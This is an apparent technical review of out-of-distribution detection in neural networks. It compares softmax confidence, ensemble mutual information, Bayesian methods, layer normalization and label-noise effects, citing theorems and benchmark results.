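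### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, which softens overconfident predictions. With $T = 10$, the MSP at $\alpha = 20$ in the table drops to 83%. But at $\alpha = 200$ the logit gap is 196, and after division by ten the MSP is still only about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ below 1. Any fixed temperature only moves the saturation farther out. With two classes, it also doesn't change how MSP ranks the inputs.

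The softmax function is not enough to produce this behavior by itself. Hein and colleagues proved a contrasting result for radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centered on the training points $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training point all the bumps vanish, so all the logits approach zero and the softmax output approaches $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point and $A$ the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{jl} - w_{kl}|$ over pairs of classes. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

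$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put every probability between 9% and 11%. The RBF network uses the same softmax and loss as the ReLU network, so the difference comes from the hidden units.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture can remove the effect entirely, but that training can suppress it within the range of real images. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), fills half of each training batch with noise images $Z$. For each one, an optimizer searches nearby for the version $u$ on which the network is most confident, and training then lowers the confidence there:

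$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}(y_i, x_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_{\lVert u - Z \rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p(k \mid u)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The search in the second term can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise images, and the search could raise that to 100%. After ACET, the two figures fell to 10% and 11%, close to the minimum possible with ten classes, and the test error did not increase. On real OOD images, the AUROC rose from 85% to 98% for photographs of house numbers but stayed at about 85% for CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with a hundred other classes.

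Hein et al. also measured how far they had to scale random noise before a network reached 99.9% confidence. For ordinary networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on house numbers. ACET raised the factor to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST, but could not prevent high confidence altogether, as the theorem predicts.

### Epistemic scores also settle

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) showed that epistemic scores from ensembles have the same limit, even though models that fit the same data can disagree far away from it. They scaled only one feature, to imitate a kind of shift they had in mind in hospital data. Each network in the ensemble ends in its own final polytope, where its logits change linearly with the feature. Its softmax saturates, so its class probabilities stop changing, and so does any score computed from them. The theorem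 covers MSP, the variance of the class probabilities across models, predictive entropy and mutual information. It applies to deep ensembles, dropout and other variational methods, which sample networks from a simplified distribution over the parameters.

The theorem requires that $V$ have no zero entries in any network's final polytope. If the scaled feature's column also has no repeated entries, each network assigns all its probability to one class. Ulmer and Cinà describe an exception at decision boundaries. If a boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis, an input near it stays near it however far the feature is scaled, so the network can remain uncertain and a small step perpendicular to the axis still changes the score. If the boundary runs at an angle to the axis, scaling the feature eventually moves the input away from it.

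An ensemble's uncertainty score can stop changing with distance and still be high. Suppose each of ten networks has saturated on either cat or dog. Predictive entropy and mutual information are then both zero if all ten choose cat, 0.47 bits if nine do, and 1 bit, the two-class maximum, if the networks split evenly. The theorem proves that the score stops responding to distance, so detection depends on whether the networks happen to have chosen different classes. It does not prove that an ensemble misses distant inputs, although Ulmer and Cinà at times write as if it did.

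When they agree, even large differences between their logits are invisible. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give the bound for the variance of one class's probability across models:

$$\operatorname{Var}[p_k] \le \mu_k (1 - \mu_k)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average probability. One network may have a logit gap of 20 and another a gap of 2,000, but both probabilities are practically 1 and the variance is practically zero.

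Ulmer and Cinà tested several methods on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. With dropout and with an ordinary ensemble, regions of constant uncertainty extended outward from the data. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble trained to make its members differ. *BaCOUn* (Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for why networks agree far from the data. Uncertainty is high there only if some of the sampled networks have decision boundaries that enclose the data, but ordinary training only favors boundaries that separate the classes. Guénais and colleagues generated artificial points at the edge of the data and trained the network to recognize them as an extra class. A Bayesian classifier built on the resulting features was uncertain far from the data.

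Bayesian methods improve on a single network here. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two classes that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the confidence below 1 at any distance, even if it covers only the last layer. To see why, suppose that far from the data the cat logit minus the dog logit grows at a different rate in each sampled network, and that these rates follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The rate is positive in 97.7% of the networks, where the probability of cat approaches 1, and negative in the rest, where it approaches 0. The average probability of cat therefore approaches 97.7%. With a standard deviation of 4, it would approach 69%.

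Neither figure is 50%, because the average gap and its spread grow at the same rate. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, adds a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The spread then grows faster than the average, and the prediction far from the training data becomes uniform over the classes.

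The growth of softmax confidence far from the training data is a weak reason to prefer epistemic scores over softmax scores. Nothing in a standard ensemble of ReLU networks makes its members keep disagreeing more as inputs move farther from the data, and the methods that do guarantee high uncertainty there need an extra component or special training data.

### Do real inputs lie that far away?

Pearce and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that it matters for image benchmarks. In two dimensions, the most obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up the coordinates of a training point. Scaling up the pixel values of a digit image makes the same digit brighter, and they ask whether a detector should flag it at all. Pixel values also have a fixed range, which a program can check before the image reaches the classifier. The OOD images in benchmarks stay within that range and differ from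 the training images in content.

They also estimated how much extrapolation worsens OOD detection in practice. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a density score computed from the same features had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation and class ambiguity together. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points short of a perfect score to OOD images whose features coincide with those of training images, which no score based on the features can detect. This split assumes their density estimate is accurate, but it suggests that extrapolation causes a minority of the errors on these benchmarks.

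Other evidence from images supports this. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied eight datasets of images and text with shifts such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and new groups of reviewers. As the shift grew, predictions tended to drift toward a constant, which for a classifier is roughly the frequency of each class in the training data. The drift appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers, though adversarial inputs were an exception. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller activations in the later layers, so the network's constants increasingly determined the output. Magnifying an input has the opposite effect on the activations, so both results can be true.

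Networks can still make confident errors when pixel values are limited to a fixed range. Hein and colleagues noted that the theorem needs an unbounded input space, and they also scaled noise images and clipped them back into the valid range. Ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%. But the images are unusual. Scaling by 8.1, the median factor for CIFAR-10, pushes about 88% of uniformly random pixel values to the maximum, so the result is mostly white.

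The reply that pixel values are bounded does not apply to inputs such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) predicts the severity of a patient's disease from a brain scan and its date, and extends Hein's theorem to the case where only some features grow. The features that stay fixed contribute a constant to each unit in the first layer, so one can treat them as part of the unit's bias and apply the original theorem to the rest. A distant enough date alone can therefore drive the classifier toward certainty, even when the scan looks ordinary.

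Hoffmann and Klein trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans of returning patients from 2016 to 2025. They report that the limiting behavior can appear only a few years beyond the training data. A Bayesian last layer reduced the overconfidence and improved the long-term predictions, but the later test sets had only 92 and 11 observations.

### Smooth activations and normalization layers

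Many current networks, including most transformers, replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, a case Ulmer and Cinà left open. A GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew linearly without limit on both sides of that range. Logits that grew like this would saturate a softmax just as ReLU logits do. However, Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for regression networks without normalization layers, and transformers have many normalization layers.

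Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number therefore leaves the result unchanged, apart from a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. If the first layer computes $Wx + b$, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha W x + b) = \mathrm{LN}(W x + b/\alpha) \;\to\; \mathrm{LN}(W x)$$

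As $\alpha$ grows, everything after the normalization receives nearly the same values, and the logits settle instead of growing. (Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, does not do this. Once training is over it scales and shifts each activation by fixed amounts, so a ReLU network remains piecewise affine.)

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that at least one layer normalization anywhere in a network keeps the trained network's expected output bounded at any distance from the data. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, and it averages over random starting weights. It also depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can give arbitrarily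 large outputs. In experiments on small networks of ordinary width, the output continued the trend at the edge of the data when there was no normalization and soon leveled off when there was, as predicted.

Bounded logits prevent the softmax probability from converging to 1, but it can still be high. If the logit gap in a two-class classifier settles at 6, its confidence stays at 99.8% however far the input moves. Layer normalization therefore removes the guarantee that confidence will approach 100%, but it doesn't give the network a way to measure how far an input is from the training data.

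Some evidence suggests that normalization also restrains confidence in language models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models became overconfident after the researchers removed their normalization layers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from below 2 percentage points to 3.4. This result concerns calibration and does not involve scaled inputs. A language model's input consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a user cannot scale it up as Hein's theorem requires.

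## Ambiguous familiar inputs and confidently classified unfamiliar ones

A detector that uses softmax uncertainty to measure unfamiliarity can flag a familiar but ambiguous input, like the point midway between the classes in the two-Gaussian example. It can also accept an unfamiliar input that lies far from any boundary, like the point ten units above a class center. Both errors occur in trained networks, though how often depends heavily on the test data.

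### Dirty-MNIST

Few of the handwritten digits in MNIST are ambiguous, so Mukhoti and colleagues made some that are. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. Blending the lists of two different digits and decoding the result gives an ambiguous picture, such as one that could be either a 4 or a 9. An ensemble of digit classifiers supplied class probabilities for each picture, and they drew several labels from those probabilities, so one picture can have conflicting labels. They filtered the pictures by the ensemble's mutual information (MI) to remove "junk" that resembled no digit.

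The resulting dataset, Dirty-MNIST, has 60,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits for training, plus 10,000 of each for testing. Both kinds of digit are in-distribution, and the out-of-distribution inputs are the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks of different designs on it. Softmax entropy separated the ordinary digits from the ambiguous ones, as it should. For clothing, entropy ranged from low to high and overlapped heavily with the values for ambiguous digits. The AUROC for clothing against all digits was 83–84% for every network. A density score computed from one network's features reached 99.9%, so those features held information that the network's softmax entropy did not capture.

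Mukhoti and colleagues call the entropy of the clothing pictures arbitrary, which is a little too strong. Half of the test digits are ordinary and half are ambiguous, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two halves:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

The AUROC for ordinary digits cannot exceed 100%, so the AUROC for ambiguous digits must be at least 66–68%. This means a clothing picture had higher entropy than a digit from the ambiguous half at least about two times in three. That half includes some fairly clear digits, because the researchers kept a wide spread of entropies. Softmax entropy helped distinguish clothing from digits, but not nearly well enough for a reliable detector.

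The confusion hurt performance more in active learning, where a model chooses which unlabeled examples a person should label next. The experiment began with 20 labeled digits and added five at a time, up to 300. With a pool of ordinary digits, the model reached 90% accuracy after 245 labels when digits were chosen by softmax entropy, and after 155 when they were chosen by an ensemble's MI. Mukhoti and colleagues then used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Accuracy peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy but reached 70% with feature density after 240 labels. A high-entropy digit in that pool was usually ambiguous, and labeling it taught the model little. MI also did well with that pool, but the comparison somewhat favors it because the researchers had used MI to filter the ambiguous digits.

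### Why one network's entropy is inconsistent

The one-dimensional experiment described earlier helps explain the wide range of entropies on clothing, because each of the five networks extrapolated differently across the gap in the training data. When Mukhoti and colleagues scored the five as an ensemble, predictive entropy was high both in the gap and where the labels overlap, but MI was high only in the gap. MI is high there because the networks disagree, and when they disagree confidently, each network's entropy is low. The same paper states this formally in a proposition.

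Write $H$ for predictive entropy, $I$ for mutual information and $A$ for average entropy, so that $A = H - I$. Take two inputs with similar predictive entropy, $|H(x_1) - H(x_2)| \le \epsilon$, and suppose the ensemble gives $x_1$ clearly more mutual information, $I(x_1) > I(x_2) + \delta$. Subtracting gives

$$A(x_1) < A(x_2) - (\delta - \epsilon)$$

One average can be lower than another only if at least one of its terms is lower than the corresponding term. So at least one network in the ensemble gives $x_1$ a softmax entropy more than $\delta - \epsilon$ below the one it gives $x_2$. If $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, that network ranks the two inputs in the wrong order, making the less familiar one appear more certain.

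The two-model ensemble from the start of this report fits the proposition. The airplane and the dark smudge have equal predictive entropy, but only the airplane has nonzero mutual information. Each model therefore gives the airplane a lower entropy than the smudge, so someone using only one model would conclude that the smudge is the less familiar input.

The proposition guarantees only one such network, but the inequality behind it also implies a result for the ensemble average. When $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the less familiar input has the lower softmax entropy on average, and a single network picked at random should be expected to get the order wrong by the average entropy gap.

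The result requires the condition on predictive entropy, but Mukhoti and colleagues drop it when they restate the result in words, claiming that higher mutual information alone implies lower entropy in some ensemble member. As a counterexample, suppose one model assigns an airplane a 90% probability of being a cat and the other assigns it a 90% probability of being a dog. The mutual information is 0.53 bits, yet each model's entropy is 0.47 bits, well above the 0.08 bits that both have for a clear photograph of a cat. Both models therefore correctly rank the airplane as more uncertain than the clear cat. The proposition applies only when unfamiliar inputs are compared with ambiguous familiar ones, not with clear ones.

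### Why curated benchmarks hide the problem

Most benchmarks consist almost entirely of clear familiar inputs. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain carefully chosen and labeled images, so only a few could reasonably belong to two classes. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that when one part of predictive entropy is known to be low, the total is a good measure of the other part. If hardly any ID image is ambiguous, high entropy nearly always comes from an OOD image, so entropy looks like a good detector of unfamiliar inputs.

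The AUROC formula shows how little a few ambiguous images matter. If a share $a$ of the ID images is ambiguous, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clear}} + a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

Suppose a score detects OOD images with an AUROC of 95% against clear familiar images and 50%, or chance, against ambiguous ones. If 2% of the familiar images are ambiguous, the overall AUROC is 94.1%, and the problem would be easy to miss. If 50% are ambiguous, the same detector's AUROC drops to 72.5%.

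Mukhoti and colleagues also reviewed ten papers on OOD detection, starting with Hendrycks and Gimpel's. Only two had tried the mutual information of an ensemble as a score, and none had examined whether ambiguous ID inputs were confused with OOD ones. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes several of the field's best-known methods.

### The "wrong question" thesis

Li and colleagues generalized this objection. Scores computed from the logits, such as MSP and softmax entropy, measure how unsure the model is about which known label to assign, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. In their view, errors that arise from this difference are irreducible, so a better formula for the score won't remove them.

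To tell trucks from cars, a classifier needs features on which trucks and cars differ. Training gives it no reason to learn what separates both of them from a dog, even though that difference is obvious to people. A dog that shares those features with trucks may then get a confident answer, like the airplane in the cat-or-dog example. In the conference version of the paper, *Position* (2025), Li and colleagues say that this mismatch has no simple fix, and they extend the criticism to distances in feature space, epistemic uncertainty and outlier exposure.

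They also built the example by training a small network, LeNet-5, on the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showing it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks. The pictures were plainly of dogs, so mislabeled images do not explain the result.

A softmax score doesn't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar, but the two may still be correlated, just as ice cream sales track air temperature fairly well. A two-class network is also close to the worst case, since it needs very few features to separate its classes. The experiments on large models are therefore more important for the thesis than the argument that the score measures a different quantity.

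### Tests on ImageNet

Many ImageNet-1K images contain objects from more than one of the dataset's thousand classes. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse, and all three are classes. The softmax divides a total probability of one among them, so the prediction looks uncertain even if the network recognizes everything in the picture.

Li and colleagues used existing human annotations to find these multi-label images. They tested two convolutional networks (ResNets) and three vision transformers (ViTs), the largest of which had been pretrained on internet-scale data. Average uncertainty was significantly higher on the multi-label images than on other ID images, across several scores. They then tried to separate the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images drawn from classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection that do not overlap with the thousand ID classes.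 The AUROC was only around 60%, lower than for ImageNet images as a whole.

For the opposite error, they looked at the "striped" class of Textures, a dataset of surface patterns. Logit-based scores separated striped textures from ImageNet images about as well as chance, and a ResNet-50 was often highly confident about them. This is probably because ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so stripes count as strong evidence for a known class, though the experiment does not test this explanation. Because striped is only one of dozens of classes in the dataset, the result shows how badly the scores can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

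A broader test covered 14 pretrained models and three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures, and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Every logit-based score had an average FPR@95 above 60% across these models and datasets. For MSP it was 66.5%, so about two thirds of the OOD images passed as ID.

That is poor, but a detector that guessed at random would accept 95%. Individual models vary widely around the averages. With MSP, the small ResNet-18 accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD and 71% of Textures, while the largest vision transformer accepted 56% and 48%. Using the highest raw logit instead of the highest probability also lowers the average on Textures from 60% to 49%.

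The two errors also compound each other in this metric, because low-confidence multi-label images force a lenient threshold, as the blurred photographs did in the earlier example. Part of the 66.5% comes from ambiguity in ImageNet, so a cleaner ID test set would lower the figure even if the network's confidence on the OOD images stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also plotted the AUROC of MSP against ImageNet accuracy for 54 models. More accurate models generally detected OOD images better. Among models with an accuracy of roughly 75% or more, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more and depended more on the pretraining data. The AUROC jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so these models had already been trained on similar images. This fits the thesis, because a network that has learned about many more things has features that can distinguish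 them. It also means the thesis matters less in practice for models with very broad pretraining.

### When the labels remain valid

In the same paper, Li and colleagues ran a test on text. They used a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model had an ID accuracy of 96.3%. They gave it pairs from two other datasets. SNLI is based on image captions, and QNLI is adapted from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia.

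At the threshold that accepts 95% of Multi-NLI, logit-based scores also accepted 95–96% of SNLI, which is no better than chance. For QNLI, the figure is 83–88% in the paper's results table but above 92% in its text.

Whether the SNLI result is a failure is debatable. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is a covariate shift. A model that can handle image captions should be confident about them, and a detector that flagged them all would discard answers that may be correct. Li and colleagues similarly note elsewhere in the paper that designers build networks to give the same prediction when an image changes in ways that don't affect its label, and that using those predictions to detect such changes works against this goal. Their stronger evidence therefore comes from semantic shifts, such as ImageNet-OOD, where no available label is right.

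### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

If ambiguity among familiar inputs harms detection, adding more of it should make detection worse. A convenient way to add it is to put wrong labels in the training set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detection methods on 396 classifiers. They trained three kinds of network on 22 label sets, some clean and some noisy, with three random seeds each, and saved each network at two stages of training.

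Some of the noise came from real annotation errors, in a set of crowdsourced CIFAR-10 labels for which three people had annotated each image. Taking the majority label left 9% of the labels wrong, and choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three people had given one left 40% wrong. All the test labels were clean.

With 9% wrong labels, the median AUROC over all methods and models fell by more than 5%. MSP's best AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 91% with clean labels, 85% with 9% wrong and 82% with 40% wrong. On a dataset of clothing photographs from shopping websites, it fell from 78% to 66% when 38% of the labels were wrong.

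Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then split the ID test images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. For MSP, the median AUROC for misclassified ID images against OOD images was about 50%, and it did not improve as the classifiers became more accurate. MSP separates inputs the classifier handles well from everything else, but it barely separates misclassified ID images from OOD images. Only four of the 20 methods reached a median of 60%, and all four use distances or statistics in feature space.

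This is a simple explanation for the link between accuracy and detection that Li and colleagues also saw. Suppose MSP has an AUROC of 95% for correctly classified images against OOD images and 50% for misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is then about 93% if the classifier is 95% accurate, and 81.5% if it is 70% accurate. A more accurate classifier appears to be a better detector mainly because it misclassifies fewer images, and MSP doesn't separate misclassified images from OOD ones.

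The kind of noise also mattered. At the same error rate, uniformly random label errors generally hurt detection more than real annotation errors did, even though classification accuracy was about the same. People tend to mislabel particular classes and images, so a network can learn where to be less confident. With uniform noise, it can only learn to be less confident about everything. If 40% of the labels are random errors, a perfect estimate of the label probabilities gives even the clearest picture of a cat an MSP of only 60%, which leaves little room for an OOD image to score lower.

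Training methods designed for wrong labels can recover much of the lost accuracy, but they do not reliably restore OOD detection. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared seven such methods. On CIFAR-100 with half of the labels corrupted, six reached accuracies between 75% and 79%, but their AUROCs on far-OOD images ranged from 57% to 76%. On near-OOD images, five of the six scored 76–77% and the other scored 48%. The paper mainly used the energy score, a smoothed version of the highest logit, but the methods ranked almost the same under MSP and entropy.

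In one comparison that isolates the effect of the labels, the DivideMix method's AUROC for misclassified ID images against OOD images was about 71% after training on clean labels and about 50% after training on noisy ones, even though the noisy version made fewer mistakes. Mao and colleagues suggest that noisy labels push difficult images into the regions between classes, where the features of OOD images also tend to collect. Most of their results come from single training runs, and the results for real annotation noise were mixed. On a large set of food photographs, the most accurate method was also the best at detecting OOD images.

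The clean-label figure of 71% is better than the 50% that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found for MSP, so a score can sometimes distinguish misclassified familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The two teams used different scores, training methods and OOD images, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also question whether a detector should let misclassified familiar images through. If a hospital sends every flagged scan to a radiologist, it is useful to flag a familiar scan that the classifier got wrong. But if the hospital is using the detector to find out when a new kind of scanner or a new disease has appeared, that flag is a false alarm. The benchmarks count it as a false alarm in both cases.

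## Disagreement between models as the alternative signal

Mutual information (MI) measures only how much several models disagree, so it gives ambiguous but familiar images a low score. This solves one of the two problems with softmax scores. The other is that unfamiliar inputs can pass as familiar. MI solves that only if the models disagree about those inputs, and in experiments they often don't.

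### Why models should disagree where data are absent

Suppose every cat in a training set has pointed ears and visible whiskers, and every dog has floppy ears and no visible whiskers. A network can classify the whole set correctly using only ears or only whiskers, so chance details such as the starting weights determine which rule it learns.

The two networks agree on new photographs of the same kind, where ears and whiskers still go together. A horned owl has pointed tufts on its head but no whiskers, so the ear network predicts cat and the whisker network predicts dog. But a fox has both pointed ears and whiskers, so both networks confidently call it a cat. The members of an ensemble therefore disagree only when an input breaks some correlation in the training data and they relied on different features in that correlation.

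By the same reasoning, independently trained networks should disagree more as inputs become less familiar. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that papers tend to demonstrate this on low-dimensional toy data.

For an ensemble of $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, MI can also be written as an average distance from the consensus:

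$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p(k) \log \frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they separate.

### Three airplanes

In this example, an ensemble of two cat-or-dog classifiers receives three photographs of airplanes. The entropies below are in nats, which use the natural logarithm (one bit is 0.69 nats).

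| Members' predictions for the airplane | Model A (cat / dog) | Model B (cat / dog) | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both uncertain | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Confident agreement | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

When the models confidently disagree, their average is 50/50, and each one's divergence from it is

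$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.676 - 0.039 = 0.637$$

MI detects this airplane, whereas either network alone would accept it with 99% confidence. If both models are instead uncertain about an airplane, softmax entropy is at its maximum but MI is zero, as it would be for a clear photograph of a cat on which the models agree. Predictive entropy is high for both airplanes, but it is also high for ambiguous familiar images.

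When both models confidently classify an airplane as a cat, no score detects the error. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, call such inputs unknown unknowns. They point out that an ensemble can show only that the hypotheses it contains conflict, not that a better one is missing.

The case for MI therefore depends on confident disagreement being common among real unfamiliar inputs. If the networks mostly make uncertain predictions on these inputs instead, MI discards that uncertainty, which is the useful part of the signal.

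### The ceiling on mutual information

The MI of an ensemble of $M$ members cannot exceed $\log M$. The average prediction includes each member's prediction with weight $1/M$, so $\bar p(k) \ge p_m(k)/M$ for every class. The ratio $p_m(k)/\bar p(k)$ is then at most $M$, so no member's KL divergence from the average can exceed $\log M$, and neither can the MI, which is the mean of these divergences. The limit is 0.69 nats for two members and 1.61 for five. An ensemble reaches it only when no two members give probability to the same class.

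Aldomà and colleagues derive a related bound for predictive entropy. At each label, the average prediction lies between $1/M$ times the largest probability that any member assigns and that largest probability itself. Taking logarithms and averaging over labels drawn from $\bar p$ gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\left[\max_m \log p_m(y)\right] \;\le\; H[\bar p] \;\le\; -\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\left[\max_m \log p_m(y)\right] + \log M$$

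They conclude that epistemic scores saturate, so different degrees of distribution shift can produce similar values. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem also predicts saturation, but for inputs very far from the data.

A ceiling harms detection only if many inputs come near it, because a detector depends on how the score ranks inputs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) reports an average MI of 0.35 for OOD images under an ensemble of four separately trained networks. The ceiling for four members is 1.39 nats, about four times as high, so it probably does not explain the detection errors of ensembles like this one.

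### Recent evidence in favor

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* gives the clearest recent result in favor of MI. It compares three measures of disagreement, each based on a different loss function. All three define epistemic uncertainty as how much a learner could expect to reduce its loss by finding out the true class probabilities.

- Log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, gives MI.
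- The Brier loss, a squared error on the probabilities, gives the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean.
- Zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, gives a measure that is zero whenever all members have the same top class.

If one member gives cat 99% and the other gives it 60%, the zero-one measure is 0, the squared distance is 0.08 and the mutual information is 0.14 nats.

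The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used three OOD datasets. They approximated the distribution over models with dropout, with an ensemble of five networks, and with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network. MI had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of OOD dataset and approximation. With the ensemble, it reached 86–87%, compared with 85–87% for squared distance and 76–78% for the zero-one measure. MI also ranked first in 14 further comparisons with ImageNet or a set of food photographs as the familiar data.

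These experiments do not include softmax entropy or any other aleatoric score. They show that MI is a good measure of disagreement, but they do not show whether disagreement detects out-of-distribution inputs better than aleatoric uncertainty does.

Raina and Schmah (2025) did make that comparison in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They reasoned that a Bayesian network should have the greatest advantage when training data is scarce, because an ordinary network then overfits and becomes confident even on OOD inputs. They sampled 500 sets of weights from each Bayesian network and compared its scores with the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over four OOD datasets.

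| Training data | Softmax entropy (ordinary network) | MI | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST digits | 46.8 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| 1,000 MNIST digits | 73.3 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| 5,000 MNIST digits | 79.4 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 90.5 | 68.7 | 91.2 |

On digits, the Bayesian scores do much better. With 500 training digits, the ordinary network did worse than chance on average, giving handwritten characters from other alphabets lower entropy than digits in about 85% of pairs. Part of the Bayesian advantage could come from better classification, since with 500 digits the Bayesian network was 93% accurate and the ordinary one 84%. But with 5,000 digits, their accuracies were within a point of each other, and MI still scored 16 points higher.

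Even here, predictive entropy did about as well as MI. Predictive entropy includes the aleatoric part that MI subtracts, so the gain on digits seems to come from averaging many plausible networks, and isolating their disagreement seems to add little.

On CIFAR-10, MI scored 22 points below the ordinary network. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, the distribution over weights that a Bayesian network starts from. They used a flexible mixture of Gaussians for the digits and a simpler Gaussian, based on weights pretrained on ImageNet, for CIFAR-10. They may be right, but the two experiments also differ in their images, network design and use of pretraining, and no experiment varies only the prior.

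Turkoglu and colleagues studied an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources than training several large networks. Singular value decomposition splits each weight matrix of a pretrained network into directions and singular values, the numbers that set each direction's strength. The ensemble's members share the directions, but each learns its own singular values. The researchers tested four members in a single run, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

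| Ensemble | AUROC of predictive entropy | AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Singular value ensemble | 83.9% | 82.7% |

Turkoglu and colleagues describe MI as the more informative score for OOD detection, but their table supports this only for the separately trained networks, where MI is better by 0.6 points. For the new method, entropy is better by 1.2 points. They also emphasize that the average MI of their ensemble was 3.4 times as high on OOD images as on familiar ones, compared with 3.0 times for entropy. But a ratio of averages is a poor guide to detection, since entropy ranked the images better despite its lower ratio.

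Another of their experiments shows how much MI depends on the way the ensemble is built. They fine-tuned on 1,020 photographs of flowers and varied the size of the random perturbation that makes the members' starting values differ. Without a perturbation, the members stayed identical and MI was exactly zero. With a perturbation of about 1%, average MI was 0.039 and accuracy was 95%. With 10%, MI rose to 0.106 and accuracy fell to 76%. The training set was the same each time, so the differences in MI cannot reflect how much the data left undetermined.

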